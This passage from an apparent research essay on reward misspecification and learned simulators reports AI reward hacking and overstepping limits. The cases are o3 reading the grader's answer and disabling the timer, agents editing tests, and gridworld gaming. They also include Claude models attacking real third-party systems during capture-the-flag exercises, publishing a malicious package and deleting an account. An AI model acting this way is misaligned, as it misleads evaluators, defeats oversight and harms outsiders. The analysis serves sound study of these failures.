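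### Changing the dynamics

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) kept the reward the same and changed the dynamics. They used a scenario from the video game Doom in which monsters across a room shoot fireballs at the player. The reward is 1 for each time step the player survives, up to 2,100. They recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained a neural network to predict what would follow each action, including whether the player would die. They then trained a small controller entirely inside this learned game and moved it to the real one.

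In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving in the learned game that had effects impossible in the real game. Some kept the monsters from shooting at all, and others extinguished fireballs that had started to form.

The network predicts a probability distribution over what comes next, and a setting called the temperature controls how random its samples are. Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures. These are the average numbers of steps survived, with standard deviations:

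| Temperature | Learned game | Real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random policy | – | 210 ± 108 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controllers scored almost perfectly in the learned game and slightly worse than random play in the real one. The controllers and the reward were the same in both games, so the difference in scores comes from the dynamics.

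The first row is a poor example of exploitation, though. At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters in the learned game never shoot, whatever the player does, so the controller had no exploit to discover. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* counts a pair as exploitable only if the learned game ranks a bad policy above a good one, which can't happen if every policy survives equally long there. Extinguishing fireballs is a much better example, but Ha and Schmidhuber don't report separate scores for it.

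Raising the temperature did not make the learned game more realistic, since fireballs moved less predictably than in the real game and the player sometimes died for no visible reason. But it made tricks that depended on the network's exact errors harder to find, and the controller that scored best in the real game had trained in a learned game that was harder than the real one. At a temperature of 1.30, the learned game was so hard that the controller learned less.

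### Dynamics that nobody wrote

On the broad view, Ha and Schmidhuber misspecified the task, because the learned game was the training environment. But it is hard to say who specified the rule that a sidestep puts out a fireball. Although they chose the network, the recordings and the temperature, they didn't write that rule. They couldn't have found it by reading the code either, because it was spread over more than a million parameters.

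They also treated the rule that fireballs can be put out as an error. The network was supposed to imitate Doom, so when the two differed, they changed the network's settings. By Turner's test, the learned game was a model of Doom, not a specification.

A defender of the broad view can reply that nobody wrote the nut-assembly reward either, and most people would still call that reward misspecified. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a specification must be written by hand. But the two cases still differ, because we can check a fireball's behavior against the real game, while only people can settle what counts as a finished assembly when they disagree about it.

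### Choosing what a controller may rely on

In *Noise and the Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey evolved controllers in simulation and then ran them on small wheeled robots. They kept the tasks the same, avoiding obstacles and seeking light, and varied the amount of random noise in the simulator. The match between real and simulated behaviour depended on the noise, and was very good when the noise was realistic.

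Jakobi later made noise part of the design. The designer first decides which features of the world the controller needs for its job. Jakobi called these the base set. The simulator models them reasonably well, with small variations so that the controller can tolerate errors. Everything else in the simulator varies randomly from trial to trial, enough that a controller relying on it will often fail.

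In the toy example, suppose the weak spot in the wall is open in a fraction q of the training episodes, and the robot can't tell which. Clipping is then worth 0.9q on average and walking is still worth 0.72, so the robot learns to walk as long as q is below 0.8. If the spot is open half the time, for example, clipping is worth only 0.45.

This depends on the robot having a good alternative to clipping. If walking were worth only 0.30, the robot would still learn to clip unless the spot was open in less than a third of episodes. It also depends on the robot being unable to see whether the spot is open. If it could, it would clip when the spot was open and walk otherwise.

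With a base set, the designer states feature by feature which dynamics belong to the task. The goal's position is in the set, but the floor's exact friction may not be. This is good evidence for a limited form of the broad view, because the designer deliberately uses some dynamics to convey what the robot should do. It counts against the stronger form, in which the whole environment is the specification, because the designer has marked most of the simulator as something to ignore.

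The method still can't protect against a fault in something the designer didn't think to vary. A designer who never suspected a weak spot will probably leave it open in every episode, although varying the wall's thickness might close it by luck.

Roboticists now commonly vary masses, friction, delays and the look of the scene during training, a practice called domain randomisation. Often the aim is to cover a range wide enough to include the real robot, which doesn't require an explicit list of what the policy may rely on. *Dropout's Dream Land* (2021) extends the idea to learned simulators. The network's parameters determine the learned world's dynamics, so changing them produces many slightly different worlds. Ha and Schmidhuber's temperature is less selective, since it also makes the fireballs, which the controller needs to learn about, less predictable.

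### A matched experiment in a learned game

The cleanest recent experiment also comes from a game. In *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, Kieto (2026) trained a policy to control a team of five heroes inside a learned version of a battle game, in episodes of 1,400 steps, and tested it in the real game. Kieto compared two versions of the learned game, one trained on matches played by other programs and one also trained on recent matches played by the policy itself.

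Kieto then froze both versions and trained the same starting policy twice in each, with the same reward and number of updates. The starting policy won 53 percent of real games. After training in the first version, the policies won 49.0 percent (294 of 600), and after training in the second they won 58.2 percent (349 of 600). The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from 3.5 to 14.7 points. These figures are for the side of the map that favours the player. No policy won on the other side, including the one that comes with the game.

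The first version accurately predicted how often towers fell in its training games. But in real games played by Kieto's final policy, it predicted 1.79 times as many falls as occurred, compared with 1.16 times for the second version. The average error over the training data did not show this problem, just as data from a robot that always walks would not show a hole in the wall.

Kieto also changed the reward. In earlier runs, the policy rose to about 30 wins in 60 real games and then dropped to eight or fewer within four to six updates. Its score inside the learned game did not predict the drop. In the real game, kills and deaths fell along with wins, because the policy was learning to avoid fights. Kieto attributes this to a reward that penalised dying and a learned game that gave too much experience for playing safely. Removing the penalty delayed the collapse by about ten updates, and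 keeping the policy close to an earlier one that had done well in real games prevented it. Kieto ran each of these variations only once.

If this explanation is right, the collapse depended on both the reward and the dynamics, as with the leaky wall. An earlier change to the reward is a more direct example. Kieto halved the reward for experience because the learned game produced too much experience. This change compensated for a fault in the dynamics, as the penalty for clipping does, and the original reward may have been fine for the real game.

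### Robots trained in imagined video

Robotics researchers now train policies inside networks that generate video of what a robot's actions would do. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows such a network generating a successful grasp where the real robot fails. A policy trained on these false successes learns to produce more of them. The paper's remedies include starting some simulated episodes close to the difficult moment, so that errors have less time to build up, and retraining the network on the improved policy's behaviour.

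On a real Franka robot arm, the average success rate over three tasks, with 30 trials each, was 51.1 percent before this training, 64.5 percent with an older method that assumes the imagined video is accurate, and 80.0 percent with the new one. The new method changes several things at once, so better dynamics alone may not explain the improvement.

*Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) comes closer to changing only the dynamics. It trained policies in three learned simulators of increasing accuracy. On one group of simulated tasks, success rose by 0.8 points with the least accurate simulator, 13.8 with the middle one, and 33.4 with the most accurate. These results show that better dynamics produce better policies. They are weaker evidence of exploitation, because an inaccurate simulator can also fail by giving the policy nothing useful to learn from.

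*Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) compared two learned simulators in real-robot experiments, using the same starting policy and the same amounts of interaction and training. In a box-packing task, success rose from 40 to 60 percent with one simulator and stayed at 40 percent with the other. Each figure comes from 25 trials, so the final difference is 15 successes against 10, which could easily be due to chance.

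*HaWMPO* (2026) changes the reward but not the learned simulator. It subtracts a penalty when the imagined video seems to have gone wrong, which reduces the harm from bad dynamics without correcting them. Its policies succeeded in 63.7 percent of simulated tasks on average, 15.0 points more than the starting policy and 2.8 more than the best competing method.

### Testing a simulator before anyone optimises against it

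Some results make learned simulators look more reliable than these experiments suggest. *WoVR+* (2026) tested two policies on three tasks, running each combination 120 times in the learned simulator and 120 times on the real robot. Simulated and real success rates had a correlation of 0.97. *DreamFAR* (2026) made a similar comparison and found a correlation of 0.71, and its learned simulator tended to overstate the robot's progress.

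Both correlations rest on six points that mix different tasks, so some of the agreement may only show that hard tasks are hard in both environments. More importantly, the policies in these comparisons had not trained in the simulator they were used to test. A simulator that let robots pass through solid objects would still rank them correctly if none had learned to exploit the flaw. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey, recommends testing learned simulators with policies that are optimising against them, to see whether those policies can exploit false contacts or errors about when an episode ends.

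Even then, exploitation doesn't always appear. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted and actual returns on a task in which an agent swings up a two-link pendulum, and found only small differences. The paper suggests that the differences are small because the agent looks only a short way ahead and replans at every step. This fits the theoretical result that errors in the dynamics do more damage over longer horizons.

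Contact with objects is harder to predict. In *DexWAC*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for robot hands in a learned simulator adapted with 50 real attempts per task. Success rose from 65.5 to 67.8 percent, but the policy collapsed when they used an earlier method's training settings. They attribute the collapse to inaccurate predictions of contact, which they say led to wrong future states and wrong rewards. They did not test this explanation by replacing only the dynamics.

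### When the imagined success is false

Replacing only one part of a learned simulator can be hard, because the reward often comes from a network that takes the generated video as input, or from the same network that generates the video. When such a system gives a success reward to a grasp that would fail in reality, either the simulated hand closed on an object that a real hand would have missed, or the simulated hand missed and the reward network misclassified the video. Running the same actions on a real robot and giving the reward network the real video could distinguish these cases. If the network now classifies the grasp as a failure, the error was in the simulated motion.

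In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a learned simulator without a reward network, so any errors they found were in the dynamics. They altered successful demonstrations, for instance by making the gripper let go too early, and carried out the altered actions to see which ones failed. They then checked whether the simulator's final image for each failed attempt looked more like the recorded failure or the recorded success. On a real robot arm picking up a cup, a simulator trained further on successful demonstrations alone produced the success-like image for 27 of 30 failures.

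After training that included altered attempts and their real outcomes, the number of false successes fell to 10 of 30 in one model and 12 of 30 in another. Xu and colleagues warn that fewer false successes don't always mean a better simulator. On one group of simulated tasks, their repaired model wrongly predicted success for only 2.5 percent of failed attempts, but it predicted failure for 99.4 percent of successful ones.

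## Language-model agents that alter or leave their test environments

A language-model agent can often edit the program that scores it, while a robot that trains in a learned simulator can exploit the simulator's errors but can't edit its scoring program. The agent may work on an ordinary computer, where it runs programs, changes files and sends network requests, and the scoring program may be on the same machine.

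### Dynamics made of files, clocks and networks

For a language-model agent, the state includes the files on the test machine, the running programs and the clock time. An action is a command, and the transition dynamics are whatever the operating system and the other programs do in response. If the tests and the scoring code are on the machine, they are also part of the state, and the agent's actions may change them.

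In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes asking OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The scoring system calculated the correct answer, compared it with the answer from o3's program, and timed the run. o3's program searched the scoring system's memory for the finished answer and returned it instead of doing the calculation. It also turned off a step that the timer relied on, so the run seemed to take almost no time.

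Unlike the leaky wall, this environment worked properly. As with the blocks in REALab, the agent could interfere with the reward process through the normal dynamics, because the programming language allows one piece of code to inspect and alter another. But unlike REALab's reward, the score in an evaluation doesn't train the model. METR takes the cheating as evidence of what earned reward during earlier training.

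Designers can often protect a score by changing the dynamics without changing the scoring rule. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US standards agency NIST, examined logs from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix real software bugs. Each of the five models compared had edited the test files at least once across 498 tasks. The edits had no effect because the benchmark restores the files before grading. In the causal diagrams of Everitt and colleagues, restoring the files removes the path from the agent's actions through the tests to its score. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for measuring reward hacking, deliberately leaves that path open.

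### Gridworlds written as text

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) adapts the nine AI Safety Gridworlds, including those with the tomato plants and the bucket, for language models. The model receives a grid of text characters. The prompt identifies the model's character and lists the available actions, but doesn't state the goal or what earns reward. In five of the worlds, the observed reward can differ from a hidden reward that measures what the designers wanted.

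They ran four models in each world, for 100 episodes of up to 50 steps. These are some of the average scores:

| World | Model | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | GPT-5-mini | 28.09 | 13.39 |
| Tomato Watering | GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| Boat Race | GPT-5-mini | 9.43 | 12.66 |
| Boat Race | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.07 | 48.42 |

In Absent Supervisor, the agent can take a shortcut across a forbidden tile. It loses reward for this only when a supervisor is present, but the hidden reward includes the penalty for every crossing.

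Çağatan and Zhao observe that models game these rewards without any training on the gridworlds, and that behaviour which looks safe can result from a misunderstanding. In a gridworld with a tile that may shut the agent down, Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned a high hidden reward for not avoiding the tile, but it had mistaken the tile for something to collect.

Çağatan and Zhao also found that reinforcement learning widens the gap between the observed reward and the hidden reward. They trained models with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters in four of the worlds. Before training, the models did badly on both rewards. Afterwards, the two largest earned an observed reward of about 22 in Boat Race but a hidden reward near 0, because they stepped back and forth on one arrow tile instead of completing laps. Çağatan and Zhao think these models were competent enough to spot a nearby reward at once, and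 settled on it before trying anything else.

The gap between observed and hidden rewards persisted despite the usual remedies, which were larger models, finer credit for individual steps, prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer record of past moves and a bonus for randomness. Çağatan and Zhao say that the gap in Absent Supervisor narrowed at 14 billion parameters, but their rounded figures don't show this. The observed and hidden rewards were about 25 and 10 in the better runs at 7 billion parameters, and about 40 and 25 at 14 billion, a difference of about 15 each time.

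Boat Race is also a weaker example of a bad reward than it seems. The trained models earned about 22 by going back and forth, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned 24.07 by completing laps. If the episodes were equally long, completing laps earned slightly more reward, so these two policies do not show the reversal that Skalse and colleagues' definition requires. The rewards for the two behaviours were too close to steer training towards the better one.

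In all of these worlds, the rules work as the designers intended, so the experiments show what happens when a reward is wrong or uninformative, but not how language models respond to faulty dynamics.

### Programs that rewrite the game

Gallego (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, describes a setup much closer to the leaky wall. Language models wrote short programs as policies for the agents in two games. In one, Cleanup, ten agents each earn a reward of 1 for every apple they collect, but apples grow back only if the river is clean enough, and cleaning it reduces the reward of the agent that does it.

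At every step, the game passed each policy the live environment object, the data structure that holds the game's entire state. The policy could use it to plan a route and was then supposed to return one of nine actions. An automatic check blocked access to files and the network but couldn't distinguish a program that only read the object from one that changed it.

Gallego asked Claude Opus 4.6 to analyse the environment and write policies that hacked the reward. It wrote five. Some changed the situation of the agents, and others overrode the rules for the river or the apples. One agent then ran each policy while the other nine played normally, with either a simple strategy or a more skilled one:

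| Policy | Reward relative to normal play, simple companions | Reward relative to normal play, skilled companions |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the agents' situation (two policies) | 2.0 and 6.1 times | 9.6 and 1.0 times |
| Overrides the rules of the game (two policies) | 45 and 59 times | 7.4 and 9.6 times |
| Combines several changes | 59 times | 9.6 times |

The policy with no gain disabled the skilled companions, who had been keeping the river clean. Overriding the rules could also improve measures of group performance, since extra apples benefit everyone, so someone monitoring those measures for cheating could see an improvement instead. One of these policies produced a group efficiency of 5.99, compared with an average of 2.75 for the best legitimate method.

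These results show what the model can do when asked to look for exploits, not that it would look for them unprompted. Gallego found no evidence of such hacking in the main experiments, where the model was only asked to get as much reward as possible.

The reward of 1 per apple was correct, and the policies didn't change it. The mistake was letting writes to the object change the game. Neither formal definition covers this directly, because writing to the object isn't one of the game's nine actions. But if we add it, it has no effect under the intended dynamics and changes the game under the actual dynamics, so the two are exploitable in the same way as the solid and leaky walls. Giving each policy a read-only copy of the object would fix the problem without changing the reward.

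### What evaluators have found

In the cases that evaluators report, the models cheated without being asked to. In 2025, METR found reward hacking in 0.7 percent of o3's runs on one large collection of tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on another collection, RE-Bench, where it occurred in every run of one task. The difference may be because o3 could read the entire scoring function on RE-Bench, although those tasks were also harder.

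A year later, METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR counts both exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment and using strategies that the task forbids as cheating. In one case, the model submitted code that revealed information about a task's hidden tests.

The cheating made the model's ability hard to measure. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the time skilled humans need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded the runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. Counting loopholes as solutions rather than failures therefore raised the estimate more than twentyfold. METR doesn't consider any of these figures reliable.

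CAISI reported lower numbers from older models in November 2025, and its cases include faults in both the test environment and the scoring. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, GPT-5 found answers online three times and o3 did so once. The scoring was correct, but the evaluators had left internet access open. On SWE-bench Verified, the tests were so weak that o4-mini passed them on five tasks without properly fixing the bug, in one case by disabling the failing check. In another benchmark, a model was supposed to take down a server by using a particular software flaw, but GPT-4o flooded the server with data instead. The server responded as a real one might, but the scoring program checked only whether it had stopped.

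NIST defines cheating on agent evaluations by what the evaluator intended, whether or not the model understood it. Evaluators therefore don't have to decide what the model knew, and the definition covers faults in both the scoring and the environment. The definition is sensible for judging whether a test measured what it was meant to measure, but it doesn't show whether the model did anything wrong.

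### Real systems behind a simulated exercise

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems. Each began as a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model had to break into a fictional company's machine and find a secret piece of text. The prompts said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access. None of the prompts listed which systems the model was allowed to attack.

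- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the main public repository of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. It used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one. It downloaded user data and deleted an account.
- An internal research model lost contact with its target and broke into another organisation's system. It stopped after recognising the name of a real company.
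- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target, then broke into a third party's machine. It had tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so didn't work.

As with the leaky wall, the environment as built differed from the one people intended. Unlike the robot, the models don't seem to have gained anything from the difference, since none of the transcripts Anthropic analysed appears to end with a captured flag. The harm fell on outsiders, and the score did not count it.

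Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July before the discovery of the Opus 4.6 case, attributed the incidents mainly to the environment. It called them closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure, since the models had reason to believe that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. Anthropic withdrew that interpretation in September, saying it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. It now found two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning about whether the environment was real, and recklessness in pursuing the task.

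The evidence for bias is strongest for Mythos 5. Researchers took the outputs it had received and showed them, one at a time, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged that 79 percent of the outputs came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly identified such outputs as real in only about 1 percent of its actions.

The researchers also edited the transcript and let the model continue from there. When the model was about to commit to publishing the package, stronger signs of a real system raised the share of replies acknowledging that the target might be real from about 11 to 88 percent, but the share that went ahead stayed at about 45 percent. When a message said outright that the host was on the public internet, the model always dropped its original route, although in 22 percent of cases it looked for a simulated alternative.

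### What the two judgements assume

On the broad view, the evaluators misspecified the exercise. They meant to supply a closed network but supplied an open one, and the models acted in the environment they found. This view assumes that people specify everything they build, including what they build by accident.

The prompt is a problem for that assumption because it was as much a part of the set-up as the network. According to the prompt, there was no internet access, but the network provided it. If the whole set-up is the specification, then it contradicts itself, and the broad view has no rule for deciding which part counts. The evaluators also didn't build the companies' systems. They were wrong about whether the models could reach those systems, much as the designer of a traffic system might be wrong about security holes in the routing infrastructure.

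Anthropic's judgement is about the models' conduct, not the exercise. It assumes that the models had enough evidence to suspect they were attacking real systems and should have weighed that evidence fairly. It also assumes that some standards apply whatever the exercise specifies, such as not risking serious harm to outsiders based on a convenient guess.

A misleading prompt excuses the models' first impression, but not necessarily what followed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prompt makes a model 99 percent sure it is in a simulation. The model then sees three independent signs, each five times as likely in the real world as in a simulation. The odds in favour of a simulation fall from 99:1 to 99:125, so the real world is now slightly more likely. The signs in an actual run aren't fully independent, since a very good replica would produce all of them, but a model that treats every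 new sign as proof of a good replica can never discover that it is wrong.

The objection is stronger for Opus 4.7, which recognised that the company was real but took it to be part of the exercise. It misjudged what it was permitted to do, which the prompt hadn't specified. Anthropic still considers the model reckless because it rarely questioned that assumption before attacking.

It is also uncertain what the models believed. Anthropic found hints of unstated doubt when it examined Mythos 5's internal activity, but it treats them as weak evidence. If Mythos 5 sincerely believed that everything was simulated, its fault was careless reasoning, but if it didn't, it had the worse fault of being willing to harm real people.

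Anthropic attributes the incidents to both a configuration error, which it calls the proximate cause, and a failure in the models' behaviour that the error exposed. A closed network would have prevented the incidents, and a more careful model might have too. In a simulated version of the exercise, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model treated the situation as fake in some way, which it was, so these rates may not carry over to the real world.

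A separate incident suggests that the misconfiguration isn't the whole explanation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet. The testers had given it internet access deliberately.

### Instructions as evidence of the intended dynamics

Unlike a simulated walker, a language model can read a statement that a wall is supposed to be solid. Such a statement describes the environment the designer had in mind, which is the information inverse reward design lacked in the leaky simulator.

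It matters whether a limit is stated as a fact or as a rule. If a robot is told the fact "The walls are solid" and then passes through one, it may conclude that the sentence was wrong, or that this wall is an exception. The rule "Do not go through walls" still applies even if the robot can pass through one. In Zave and Jackson's notation, the fact belongs to D, the domain assumptions, and the rule to S, the specification. The prompts in the four incidents contained a false statement of fact, that there was no internet access, but no rule about which systems were off limits.

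Anthropic's experiments with Opus 4.7 show the difference. Researchers added different pieces of text to its transcript and measured how often it still acted against the real company's system:

| Text added | What it conveyed | Still acted against the system |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | About 69 percent |
| A record showing that the company had existed for years | The target is real | About 67 percent |
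| A notice on the system forbidding access | Access is not permitted | About 23 percent |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | Access is not permitted | 0 percent |

Facts about the target made almost no difference, since the model already thought the target was real. Rules made a large difference, but their effect can fade quickly. Mythos 5 stopped 90 percent of the time when a reminder of the exercise's scope was the last thing it had read, but only 40 percent of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier.

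CAISI has rewritten its prompts because of the cheating it found. In the server exercise, taking the server down by any method other than the specified flaw now counts as a failure. CAISI also relaxed an old rule that had forbidden reasonable steps, such as downloading the software's source code to study it. In the gridworlds, when Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps in Boat Race, its average hidden reward rose from −9.06 to 21.96. They describe its earlier behaviour as an exploit, but its observed reward had also been low, at −19.94, so it was probably failing for lack of information that the instruction then supplied.

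Instructions help less when the model already knows what people want. METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the graphics-chip program followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On another task, METR added several instructions, including one not to cheat, and ran o3 20 times with each, but they had almost no effect. When the prompt presented the task as research with real-world consequences, o3 still hacked it in 14 of 20 attempts. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five models in a set of cybersecurity tests tried to get around the rules, although each task stated them clearly.

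A rule in a prompt therefore works differently from a change to the environment. An agent can ignore a rule against editing the tests, but it can't gain anything by editing them if the scoring program restores them first. But a rule can cover cases that nobody thought to block. An instruction to attack only the named machines would have ruled out attacking others on the internet, even though nobody knew that the agent had internet access.

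If an agent understands a clear rule and breaks it, the cause may lie in the environments where the model trained, since it is hard to blame how the evaluator specified the exercise. Anthropic looked for biased reasoning in Mythos 5's training and found mostly mild cases. In 42 percent of the episodes it flagged, the model argued that the tests wouldn't check for a violation. In some computer tasks, a flaw had made the intended solution unavailable, and the model guessed passwords or invented data, which it justified by correctly noting that the website was simulated. Anthropic suspects that so much training in simulations may have biased its models towards assuming they are in one. However, it found no single root cause, and these behaviours didn't become more common as training went on.
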